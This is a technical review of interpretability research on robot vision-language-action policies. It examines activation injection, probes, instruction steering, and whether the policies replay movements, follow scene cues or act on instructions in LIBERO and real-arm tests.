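The tests so far change the text and observe the robot. This shows whether an instruction had an effect, but not where in the network or when in the episode it acted. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* studies where the instruction acts by copying a policy's internal state from one run into another, and *When Does Language Matter?* studies when by measuring how strongly the words influence each action.

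### Three tools for studying a network

At each layer, a policy computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every image patch, piece of text and planned action. The vectors at the last layer determine the robot's movement.

Activation injection records the vectors during run A and writes them over the matching vectors in run B at every time step t:

h_t (run B) ← h_t (run A), at the chosen layers.

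The remaining layers then compute as usual. If the robot in run B now behaves as it did in run A, the copied vectors were enough to produce that behavior.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer's vector, without changing the vector, to predict a property such as which kind of instruction the policy received. If the predictions are accurate, that layer contains the information.

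A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned patterns. Here it used 64 patterns at a time, chosen from a set with four or eight times as many patterns as the vector has entries. Researchers can often match a pattern to something recognizable, such as a bowl or the act of opening, then suppress or amplify it and see whether the robot's behavior changes.

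### How the claim about blank instructions changed

The workshop abstract of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which covers three models and more than 25,000 episodes, reports that policies did as well with a blank instruction as with the right one (p > 0.24). A probe distinguished the kinds of prompt with 99.3% accuracy, yet behavior did not change, so the researchers concluded that language is "read but not used".

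The November 2026 version covers six models and more than 420,000 episodes, and makes a weaker claim. All five policies that take instructions encode them, and four of the five give them less weight than vision when the scene alone identifies the goal. The success rates below, in per cent, contradict the original claim for π0.5.

| Policy and instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
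| π0.5, right | 92.8 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| π0.5, blank | 55.0 | 31.6 | 5.8 | 56.6 |
| X-VLA, right | 95.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 87.6 |
| X-VLA, blank | 48 | 60 | 10 | 28 |

The p-value in the abstract meant only that the researchers had not detected a difference, not that there was none. Choosing easy suites cannot explain the reversal for π0.5 either, because the model now loses at least 29 points on every suite. It also responds to swapped instructions: when it was given another task's instruction, its success on the scene's own task fell from 91.5% to zero on Goal and from 100% to 64.7% on Spatial, although the Spatial figure comes from only 34 episodes.

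GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of the GR00T N1.7 used in other studies, shows a similar contrast between suites. Averaged over several kinds of altered prompt, its success rate fell from 97.0% to 18.9% on Goal but only from 99.0% to 73.3% on Object.

### Why decodable information may have no effect

A probe can show that a layer contains information about the instruction, but testing whether the policy uses that information requires changing the layer's vector. For example, suppose the vector is h = v + c·d, where d is a fixed direction and c is +1 if the instruction names the soup and −1 if it names the milk. A probe can recover c perfectly by measuring h along d. But if the later layers use only the part of h along a direction u at right angles to d, then u·h = u·v, which does not depend on c, and the robot makes the same movement for both instructions.

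The 99.3% figure is also limited evidence because the probe had to recognize only the category of the prompt. Telling an empty string or "Move slowly" from a normal instruction is easier than identifying the object the instruction names. Other probes identified the task almost perfectly in OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, but in most LIBERO scenes a probe could do that from the image alone.

One experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* may be a real case of task information that is present in the network but doesn't affect the policy's actions. In the last layer of π0.5's action network, the researchers found the 20 of 1,024 numbers that best distinguished four Goal tasks, and replaced them with values from a run of a different task. In three of five task pairs, the policy still completed its original task every time, and in a fourth it did so 67% of the time. Replacing all 1,024 numbers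 reduced success to zero in four of the five pairs. However, replacing 15 numbers linked to the direction of movement did equally little harm, so any small replacement at this layer may have little effect.

The paper also claims that π0.5 needs an object name to start a task but does not use the name to decide where to go. Its evidence is that changing the name had no statistically significant effect on the gripper's final position. Final position is a poor test of which object the robot chose. Every Object task ends at the basket and every Spatial task at the plate, so the gripper would finish in much the same place whatever it had picked up. Zhang and colleagues recorded where π0.5 first closed its gripper in Object scenes, and the name made a large difference to that position.

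### Restoring success without an instruction

The researchers then ran π0.5 with the correct instruction, recorded activations from its vision-language model, and inserted them into runs with a blank instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent, each from 50 episodes.

| Suite | Right instruction | Blank | Blank, with recorded activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90 | 6 | 80 |
| Object | 92 | 22 | 70 |
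| Spatial | 88 | 62 | 78 |

The gains on Goal and Object are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain on Spatial could be (p = 0.13). The paper calls the source of these activations the "visual pathway" and concludes that vision selects the action.

That conclusion does not follow. The vision-language model had processed the right instruction along with the images, so the recorded activations could carry the instruction into the blank run. On Goal they almost certainly did, because the first image does not reveal the task. Later images from the recorded run could reveal it, but the robot has to set off in the right direction first. Isolating vision would require recording the activations for the image patches while the instruction was blank or wrong, and injecting only those.

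OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 14 to 15% of episodes after the same kind of injection on these three suites. The researchers suggest that a single network mixes vision and language more thoroughly. But Xie and Alanwar found that, with its activations unaltered, this policy succeeds almost every time on Object even when the instruction is blank. Injection must have disrupted the policy there, so the 15% does not measure how much its success depends on vision.

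### Editing the representation of the instruction

A later experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* comes closer to isolating the instruction. The researchers replaced each instruction with an equally long string of function words, which carry no information about the task. They then edited the activations at one layer of the vision-language part, mainly at the positions that normally hold the instruction.

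For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the edit replaced those activations with their averages under the real instruction. For the other three policies, it added the average difference in activations between the real instruction and the filler at each position. The controls were random edits of the same size and edits taken from a different task. The table shows the robot's success rate on the chosen task, in per cent.

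| Policy and suite | Real instruction | Filler | Filler, edited | Filler, random edit | Filler, another task's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Goal | 93 | 8 | 91 | 4 | 1 |
| GR00T N1.5, Goal | 91 | 3 | 93 | 10 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, Object | 92 | 0 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| X-VLA, Goal | 96 | 2 | 56 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100 | 20 | 27 | 20 | 0 |

For the first four policies, this is good evidence that the representation of the instruction sets the goal, because the scene and the filler text stayed the same and only an edit from the right task restored success. This kind of edit failed on OpenVLA-OFT, but that policy may still have such a representation, since it completed every episode with the real instruction.

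The edit also helps show where the instruction acts in the network. In π0.5, adding one direction at every instruction position in layer 2 restored success in 113 of 150 episodes. Edits at layer 5 also worked, but edits at layers 9 and 13 did not work in a pilot, which suggests that the instruction has its effect early in the 18-layer vision-language model. In X-VLA, the edit also had to cover the activations for the image patches because the encoder spreads the instruction into them. This is direct evidence that activations at image positions can contain the instruction, at least in this model.

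Sparse autoencoders captured much of the same signal. At layer 5, a direction built from 32 of their patterns steered π0.5 to the chosen task in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 74 for the full direction. In X-VLA, the usual edit worked in 50 of 90 episodes, but averaging it over all positions reduced this to 14. Much of the information therefore lies in how the positions differ.

The experiment included no competing instruction, so it cannot show why a policy such as OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene in Object when the scene and instruction conflict. The edits also came from tasks that each policy could already do in the same scene.

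### Injecting another task's activations

The researchers also injected activations from a run with one target into a run with another target in the same scene. They report that this steered every tested policy with separate vision-language and action networks toward the injected target. They also report "same-scene" success rates of 72 to 88% for OpenVLA-OFT, but those activations came from runs of the same task, so the rates measure how well the policy tolerates injection, not whether it changes target.

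In the main experiment, the robot faced task B's scene with task B's instruction, while the researchers overwrote two layers of π0.5's action network with activations from a run of task A, usually in a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the direction of the resulting actions was closer to that of normal task A runs than to that of normal task B runs. With random vectors of the same size, this happened in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about the rate expected by chance.

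The rate was 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, 52.8% for X-VLA, 52.1% for SmolVLA and 6.7% for GR00T N1.5. These figures are only roughly comparable because they use different measures of similarity. A different measure, which excludes near-ties, gives 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

The paper interprets the rate near 100% for π0.5 as evidence of movements tied to fixed coordinates, but the rate is mostly a consequence of the method. The two overwritten layers are the last of 18, so almost nothing after them can respond to the new scene. The paper also reports that copying the random noise from which π0.5 starts, along with these layers, made the network produce exactly the recorded actions.

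A test on a real UR10e arm supports this reading. The researchers moved the source task's object by 10 to 15 cm and injected activations recorded before the move. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without injection, the policy reached for the new position when given the instruction for that object. As the researchers note, the fixed coordinates therefore came from the recorded activations.

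The effect of injecting activations also depended on where they were injected. In SmolVLA, overwriting activations in the action network redirected the robot in 78.6% of LIBERO episodes, compared with 25.6% for the vision-language part. The paper concludes that the vision-language part chooses the goal and the action network produces the movement. The instruction edits support the claim about the goal. The injections are weaker evidence for the claim about movement, because activations close to the output will control the movement in almost any network.

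### When the words matter during an episode

*When Does Language Matter?* used LIBERO instructions translated into nine languages to find the steps where runs go wrong. At each step, it compared a hidden vector from about the middle of the network under the English and translated instructions. The differences were concentrated in a subset of steps, which were largely the same across languages within a task.

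They also measured how sensitive each action was to the text in English runs. Let g_lang be the average size of the change in the action for a small change in a text vector, and g_vis the same for an image vector. The language sensitivity at step t is

r_t = g_lang / (g_vis + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Steps with a high ratio also tended to be those where translation changed the hidden vector most. The researchers labeled the top half of steps "language-critical". The ratio is an indirect measure, since it also rises when the action becomes less sensitive to the image, and it describes tiny changes to the text vectors rather than the replacement of a whole sentence.

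To find out what the robot was doing when language caused trouble, the researchers examined 100 failed runs with translated instructions. They assigned each to the first action after which the run could not recover:

| Action | Failures |
|---|---|
| Moving to the target | 53 |
| Grasping | 18 |
| Placing | 10 |
| Opening or closing | 9 |
| Turning a control | 7 |
| Pushing | 3 |

This is the expected pattern if the instruction matters most before the arm's approach reveals the task. But the pattern could also arise because nearly every task begins with a movement toward something, few involve pushing, and counting the first fatal error favors early actions. Counting failures with English instructions in the same way would show how much of the pattern is due to language.

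*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also found that disrupting the policy early in an episode does more harm than disrupting it later. Suppressing autoencoder patterns in GR00T N1.5 only early in Goal episodes lowered success from 100% to 73%, the same as suppressing them throughout. Suppressing them only in the middle or only late left success at 92 to 93%. Not all of those patterns represented language, so this is evidence that early decisions matter in general.

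Correcting the policy only at the language-critical steps is a better test of those steps. At each selected step, the researchers moved the hidden vector toward an average of the five most similar vectors from English recordings. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the nine languages and four suites.

| Policy | No correction | Random steps | Language-critical steps | All steps |
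|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 57.8 | 62.5 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| π0.5 | 57.5 | 65.4 | 81.1 | 80.5 |

Correcting only the critical steps worked about as well as correcting every step, and better than correcting the same number of randomly chosen steps. This supports the claim that language matters more at some steps than at others.

OpenVLA-OFT stayed at 11 to 16% on Goal even with the correction, so its average gain came from suites where the scene usually identifies the task. The correction probably made the foreign text less disruptive without helping the policy identify the task.

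π0.5 rose from 11–17% to 52–62% on Goal. If the search covered English recordings of all ten tasks, the translated sentence must have left enough information in the hidden vector to find recordings of the right one. The uncorrected policy had that information and mostly failed to act on it.

The researchers also trained OpenVLA-OFT on Chinese instructions, using either all steps or only the critical half. Success on Goal rose from 9.8% to 76.4% with all steps and to 72.0% with the critical half. Over the four suites, the two versions were practically equal, at 85.6% and 85.5%. (The paper prints 86.8% for the version trained on all steps, but its own suite scores average 85.6%.)

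After training on a random half of the steps, the policy scored 0.0% on both Goal and Long. It had scored 65.0% on Long beforehand, so the training must have damaged it. The random half is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much the choice of steps helped.

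## Replayed movements, scene-cued goals and instruction-set goals

Copying activations between runs can show which input steers the robot, but not whether the robot is moving toward an object, moving toward a remembered place or repeating a movement. Researchers have described similar failures as memorized trajectories, visual shortcuts and ignored language. These descriptions imply different behavior when a tester moves an object or changes the instruction.

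### Four explanations and their predictions

In trajectory replay, the policy repeats a movement from training regardless of where the objects are. A policy with a scene-cued goal recognizes the scene, picks the target usually paired with that scene in training, and tracks that target by camera. A policy with an instruction-set goal tracks whatever object the instruction names.

A look-up resembles an instruction-set goal. Each trained sentence selects one stored behavior, and a new sentence selects the behavior of the most similar trained sentence. Chen and colleagues express the contrast in two formulas. Let r(l) be the thing that instruction l refers to, and g(o, r(l)) that thing as the policy finds it in the image o. A policy with an instruction-set goal follows

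π(a | o, l) = π(a | g(o, r(l))),

while a look-up follows

π(a | o, l) = π(a | k(l)), where k(l) is the trained instruction nearest to l.

The second formula no longer includes the image. This is an idealization, because the policy may still use the camera image to adjust a stored behavior while the robot carries it out. The policy could store a rigid movement or only a place to reach for.

The table gives the predictions, and the policies in brackets mostly matched the predictions in their cells. "Replay" means a movement that the scene triggers, since the look-up column covers movements that the sentence triggers.

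| Test | Replay | Scene-cued goal | Look-up | Instruction-set goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target trades places with another object (Object) | Old place (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5) | Moved target | Old place (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5) | Moved target |
| Target removed | Grasps air at the old place (the policy in LIBERO-PRO) | No clear prediction | Grasps air at the old place (the policy in LIBERO-PRO) | No clear prediction |
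| Instruction names another object in view (Object) | Original target (OpenVLA-OFT) | Original target (OpenVLA-OFT) | Named object's training place (π0, π0.5) | Named object |
| Blank instruction (Object) | Scene's own task (OpenVLA-OFT) | Scene's own task (OpenVLA-OFT) | Some default | Some default |
| Another trained instruction (Goal) | Same movement as before | Same target as before | Instructed task (OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, GR00T N1.7) | Instructed task (OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, GR00T N1.7) |
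| Untrained task | Scene's usual task (OpenVLA-OFT) | Scene's usual task (OpenVLA-OFT) | A similar trained task (π0.5) | Requested task, if the policy has the skill |

No single row separates all four explanations. OpenVLA-OFT appears in different columns for Object and Goal. The blank-instruction row omits π0 and π0.5. Depending on the study, π0.5 completed the scene's own task in under a third to over 60% of episodes. π0 usually failed at that task, but the tests did not record what it did instead.

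### Reaching for an empty or wrong place

Zhou and colleagues report that when they removed the salad dressing from the table, the robot still reached for its usual place and grasped air. They don't say how often this happened, and the caption of the picture they cite describes replacing the dressing with soup. If the robot did grasp air, it could have been replaying a movement or looking up a location. It could also have been pursuing a goal, because a policy whose target is missing has nothing to track and no training example of what to do instead.

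Moving the target but keeping it in view is a better test. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the target and another object in five Object scenes, kept the instruction the same and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five policies, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0, first closed the gripper at the target's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the target. π0.5 closed it there in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved target in 42.

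*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a policy that puts a named fruit on a plate. When the target and another fruit traded places, the robot grasped the target in 3 of 18 episodes and reached for the target's old place in the other 15. When the scene stayed the same and the instruction named another fruit, the robot went for the original target in all ten episodes. The scene evidently determined where this robot reached, and it mostly reached for a place rather than a particular fruit.

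A robot can go to a remembered place without replaying a fixed movement. Chen and colleagues swapped the target with another object, then moved that object 10 cm. In all nine runs, π0.5 followed the substitute to its new position, which a fixed movement would have missed. Nine runs is a small sample, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that π0.5 usually follows a target moved by 10 cm.

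The black-frame tests in LIBERO-Plus are also evidence against blind replay, because the policies failed without any camera and several still completed many tasks with only the wrist camera. But a policy could use vision to guide a movement without using it to choose the destination. Zhang and colleagues found that the part of π0.5 that plans actions attends less to the target when the gripper is farther from it, particularly in the wrist camera's image. They suggest that close-up vision refines a reach the policy has already chosen.

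Their distance test on Goal supports this reading. They moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle to new positions and left the old places empty. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the target.

| Policy | Moved under 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
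| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

OpenVLA-OFT comes closest to replaying movements. It follows 97% of swapped instructions on Goal, yet here it closed on the target in only two of 40 episodes when the target had moved less than 20 cm. A look-up that retrieves nearly rigid movements explains both results, while an instruction-set goal explains only the first. However, the two studies may have used different versions of the policy.

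### Trained sentences and untrained requests

If a policy obeys a swapped instruction on Goal, its goal or movement does not depend on the scene alone, since the scene stays the same. The policy could still be looking up one of ten stored behaviors, one for each sentence, rather than using the instruction to set a goal. Only a request it was not trained on can distinguish these two explanations, and only if the policy has the skills the request needs.

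In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Quanyi Li (2025) designed 20 tasks that each combined a grasp location and a placement location the policy had learned to reach in different tasks. For example, the policy had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on the cabinet, and now had to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Across 200 runs each, π0 succeeded in 9%, OpenVLA-OFT in 1%, π0-FAST in 15% and UniVLA in 21%.

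Li then showed that π0 had the skills. Its success rate rose to 69% when Li gave it the instruction for one trained task and switched to the instruction for the other partway through the episode.

In a second method, Li recorded π0's activations at the instruction's positions in every layer for each trained task. He averaged them over all time steps of 20 demonstrations and called the result a "text latent", written 𝒯 here. Adding 𝒯 to the activations under a blank instruction restored most of the trained behavior, as these success rates (in per cent) show.

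| Instruction given to π0 | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Blank | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Blank, with text latent added | 94 | 82 | 81 |

The text latent stays the same throughout the episode, so π0 can carry out a trained task with what amounts to a fixed task label. Li also converted text latents back into the nearest vocabulary entries. The resulting strings were mostly unreadable, with a few surviving words such as "black" and "stove", but one set still produced 68% success on Spatial.

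To combine two tasks, Li changed the activations h at each time step t:

h_t ← h_t + (1 − 2t/λ)(𝒯₁ − 𝒯₂),

where λ is roughly the length of an episode. At the start this strengthens the first task and suppresses the second. The effect shrinks to nothing at the halfway point and then reverses. π0's success rate on the untrained tasks rose from 9% to 83%.

These results fit well with a look-up of stored behaviors. π0 had stored both behaviors and could join them, but the new instruction did not make it do so, and Li had to supply the two tasks and the timing. The results also count against rigid replay in π0, because the arm had to move between two places along a path that no demonstration contained. OpenVLA-OFT still scored 0% with instruction switching, so its failures may be due to more rigid movements.

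Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in π0.5. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 runs and labeled what the robot did. The usual behavior could still be correct in 90 runs. In the other 291, the robot repeated or combined trained behaviors 87% of the time and followed the change, at least approximately, only 10% of the time (29 runs). A second person labeled 117 of the runs and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behavior came from training.

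Chen and colleagues also tested whether π0.5 looks up the trained instruction most similar to the one it is given. They took 45 Goal runs in which a changed instruction had led π0.5 to do a different trained task, and compared its internal representation of that instruction with those of the ten trained ones. In 34 runs, the closest trained instruction was the one for the task the robot had carried out. Comparing only the words identified that task in 22 runs. This supports the look-up account of how π0.5 chose among trained tasks, but it doesn't show how often π0.5 behaves this way, because they selected runs that ended in a trained task.

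The exceptions are consistent with the policies having some goals. In Hou and Zhao's tests, for example, π0.5 fetched a newly named object in 29.3% of episodes, although a learned association between names and places could explain part of that.

Varying the training layouts can discourage a policy from replaying one memorized movement for each instruction. On a real UR5e arm, Chen and colleagues compared 400 demonstrations in one layout with 400 spread over four layouts. In the four-layout data, the same instruction required different reaches, so a policy could not have learned the data properly from the instruction alone. With the target in new positions, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and the policy trained on four succeeded in 30. Pairing demonstrations from different layouts in each training update raised this to 35.

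### The same instruction with different images

If a policy is a pure look-up, changing the image should also leave the direction of movement unchanged. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LA4VLA* on a policy they had built from a 1-billion-parameter vision-language model. They trained it on short movements in one direction, with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". Then they removed or replaced the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed, with 100 cases per condition.

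They measured how often the arm ended up on the instructed side of its starting point, where guessing would give 50%. They also calculated the cosine between the arm's overall displacement and the demonstrated one, which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Image | Moved to the instructed side (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 0.95 |
| Removed | 63 | 0.16 |
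| Another image from the same scene | 66 | 0.37 |
| Image from the opposite movement | 35 | 0.03 |

With the original image, movements for different instructions were on average 2.35 times as far apart as movements for the same instruction. In the other conditions this ratio was between 1.03 and 1.13, so giving the opposite instruction hardly changed the movement.

The image strongly affected which way this policy moved, so the policy was not a pure look-up. But the image alone did not determine the direction. If it had, nearly all the movements should have gone the wrong way when the image came from the opposite movement, but 35% still went the instructed way. The instruction may have caused that, but so may the robot's state, which Lin and colleagues left unchanged.

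A missing image is unfamiliar input, like a blank instruction, so the 63% is hard to interpret. The conflicting images are stronger evidence because they are ordinary images from training. However, an image taken during a short downward movement may itself reveal that the arm should move down. The result is therefore more relevant to the middle of an episode than to the choice of a target at its start. It also comes from a policy trained only on such short movements.

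Lin and colleagues proposed pretraining on 33,000 short recordings with instructions and movements but no images. Their best LIBERO average was 96.28%, 3.43 points above the baseline. That gain is weak evidence of better instruction following, since a policy can identify the task from the scene in most of LIBERO.

### When a name stands for a place

In another test, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the wine bottle to where the cream cheese had been. He then steered π0 with the text latents and word vectors for the wine bottle task. The robot went to the bottle's old place and took the orange juice, although the bottle was within reach. Across four such tasks, π0 succeeded in 85% of runs. Li concluded that, to π0, "cream cheese" refers to whatever is now where the cream cheese used to be.

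He reports that five of the ten Object targets stand in the center of the scene in training and the other five at the top right. In a further test, he used only two instructions for the whole suite, telling the policy to fetch the cream cheese whenever the target was in the center and the alphabet soup whenever it was at the top right. π0 still delivered the scene's own target in 94% of runs, π0-FAST in 86%, OpenVLA-OFT in 99% and UniVLA in 90%.

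Li took this as evidence that all four policies connect names with places. That does not follow for OpenVLA-OFT, because a policy that ignored its instruction would also have fetched the scene's own target. In Zhang and colleagues' renamed-target test, OpenVLA-OFT always went to the scene's own target, while π0 went to the named object's training place in 197 of 200 episodes and π0-FAST did so in 191 of 200. The name therefore determined the destination for π0 and π0-FAST, but not for OpenVLA-OFT.

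### The conflicting results for π0.5 on Object

When Jiang and colleagues named another object in Object scenes, π0.5 still approached the original target in 86.5% of trials and completed the task with it in 69.5%. Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5 completed the task with the original target in only 30% of episodes, less than half Jiang and colleagues' completion rate.

The choice of names could produce a gap this large. In Li's two-instruction runs, the named object always had the same training place as the scene's own target, and π0 fetched that target 94% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' 200 episodes, the two objects never shared a training place, and π0 never went to the scene's target first. π0.5 mostly follows the same rule, so its score should also depend heavily on which names the tester uses.

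Xie and Alanwar used all five possible names in each scene, which makes 50 pairs of scene and name. If Jiang and colleagues mostly used names of objects that had the same place in training as the original target, both results could be correct. If Jiang and colleagues also used all 50 pairs, this explanation fails, because π0.5 should then often have gone for a third object, but it went for the original target or the named object in 99.5% of their trials. A difference in the trained weights would then be the more likely cause of the differing results.

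Other evidence, including the 32.0% from the wrong-instruction probe, supports the lower figure, so the 86.5% is a poor basis for saying that π0.5 generally ignores names on Object. Publishing the outcome for each pair of scene and name would probably settle the matter.

### Two competing routes inside π0.5

π0.5 reached the moved target in some episodes, which a look-up alone doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues traced this to two routes by which the instruction reaches the network's planned actions. In one, the image patches take in information from the instruction and the actions then read the patches. In the other, the actions read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in the five Object scenes where the target had traded places with another object. The table counts where the gripper first closed in 200 episodes.

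| Blocked route | Moved target | Target's old place | Other training place | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 |

In two of the five scenes, the moved target was at the other position used in training. Zhang and colleagues did not count gripper closings on the target in those scenes as reaching it, because the policy could also have been moving to a memorized position.

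Blocking the route through the image eliminated the reaches that followed the target. Blocking the direct route more than doubled such reaches and raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. π0.5 therefore has something like both an instruction-set goal and a look-up, and they compete when the target has moved. In the original scenes both lead to the same place, and the robot still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Training on those scenes did little to favor one route over the other.

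Blocking either route in π0 never produced a reach that counted. When an object moved, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the image followed it, while π0's did not. The two policies often fail in the same way, but only π0.5 shows signs of locating the named object.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one, without retraining π0.5. Across the ten Object tasks with exchanged positions, the gripper closed on the target first in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, so many of the original failures were not due to a lack of skill.

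### A test that could separate all four

No published experiment appears to have both moved the target and given an unaltered policy a blank or swapped instruction. Zhou and colleagues allow most of LIBERO-PRO's changes to be combined, but exclude task changes to avoid impossible requests.

The closest result is in the last row of the table above, where the instruction could not reach π0.5's actions by either route. The gripper closed at one of the two training places in 160 of 200 episodes. It closed on the moved target in only 11, seven of them at the other training place. This suggests that without an instruction, π0.5 returns to remembered places rather than tracking a goal through the scene. But the network had not been trained with those connections blocked, and swapping the objects also changed the scene that might have cued a goal.

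A direct test could use an Object scene with the target moved to a new spot and its old place left empty. The tester would name another object in view, chosen so that its training place is the other of the two and it is not standing there now. The four explanations then predict four different places for the gripper's first closing:

- the original target's old place, for replay triggered by the scene
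- the original target's new place, for a scene-cued goal
- the named object's training place, for a look-up
- the named object itself, for an instruction-set goal

Repeating the test with a blank instruction would distinguish replayed movements from scene-cued goals without a name in the instruction competing with the scene. OpenVLA-OFT is the best candidate, since it still completes nearly every unmodified Object task when its instruction is blank. The tester should move the target by perhaps 5, 10 and 20 cm. A policy that replays a rigid movement would miss even at short distances. A policy that moves to a remembered place and then corrects visually would miss only at longer distances. A policy with a scene-cued goal should follow the target as far as the arm can reach.
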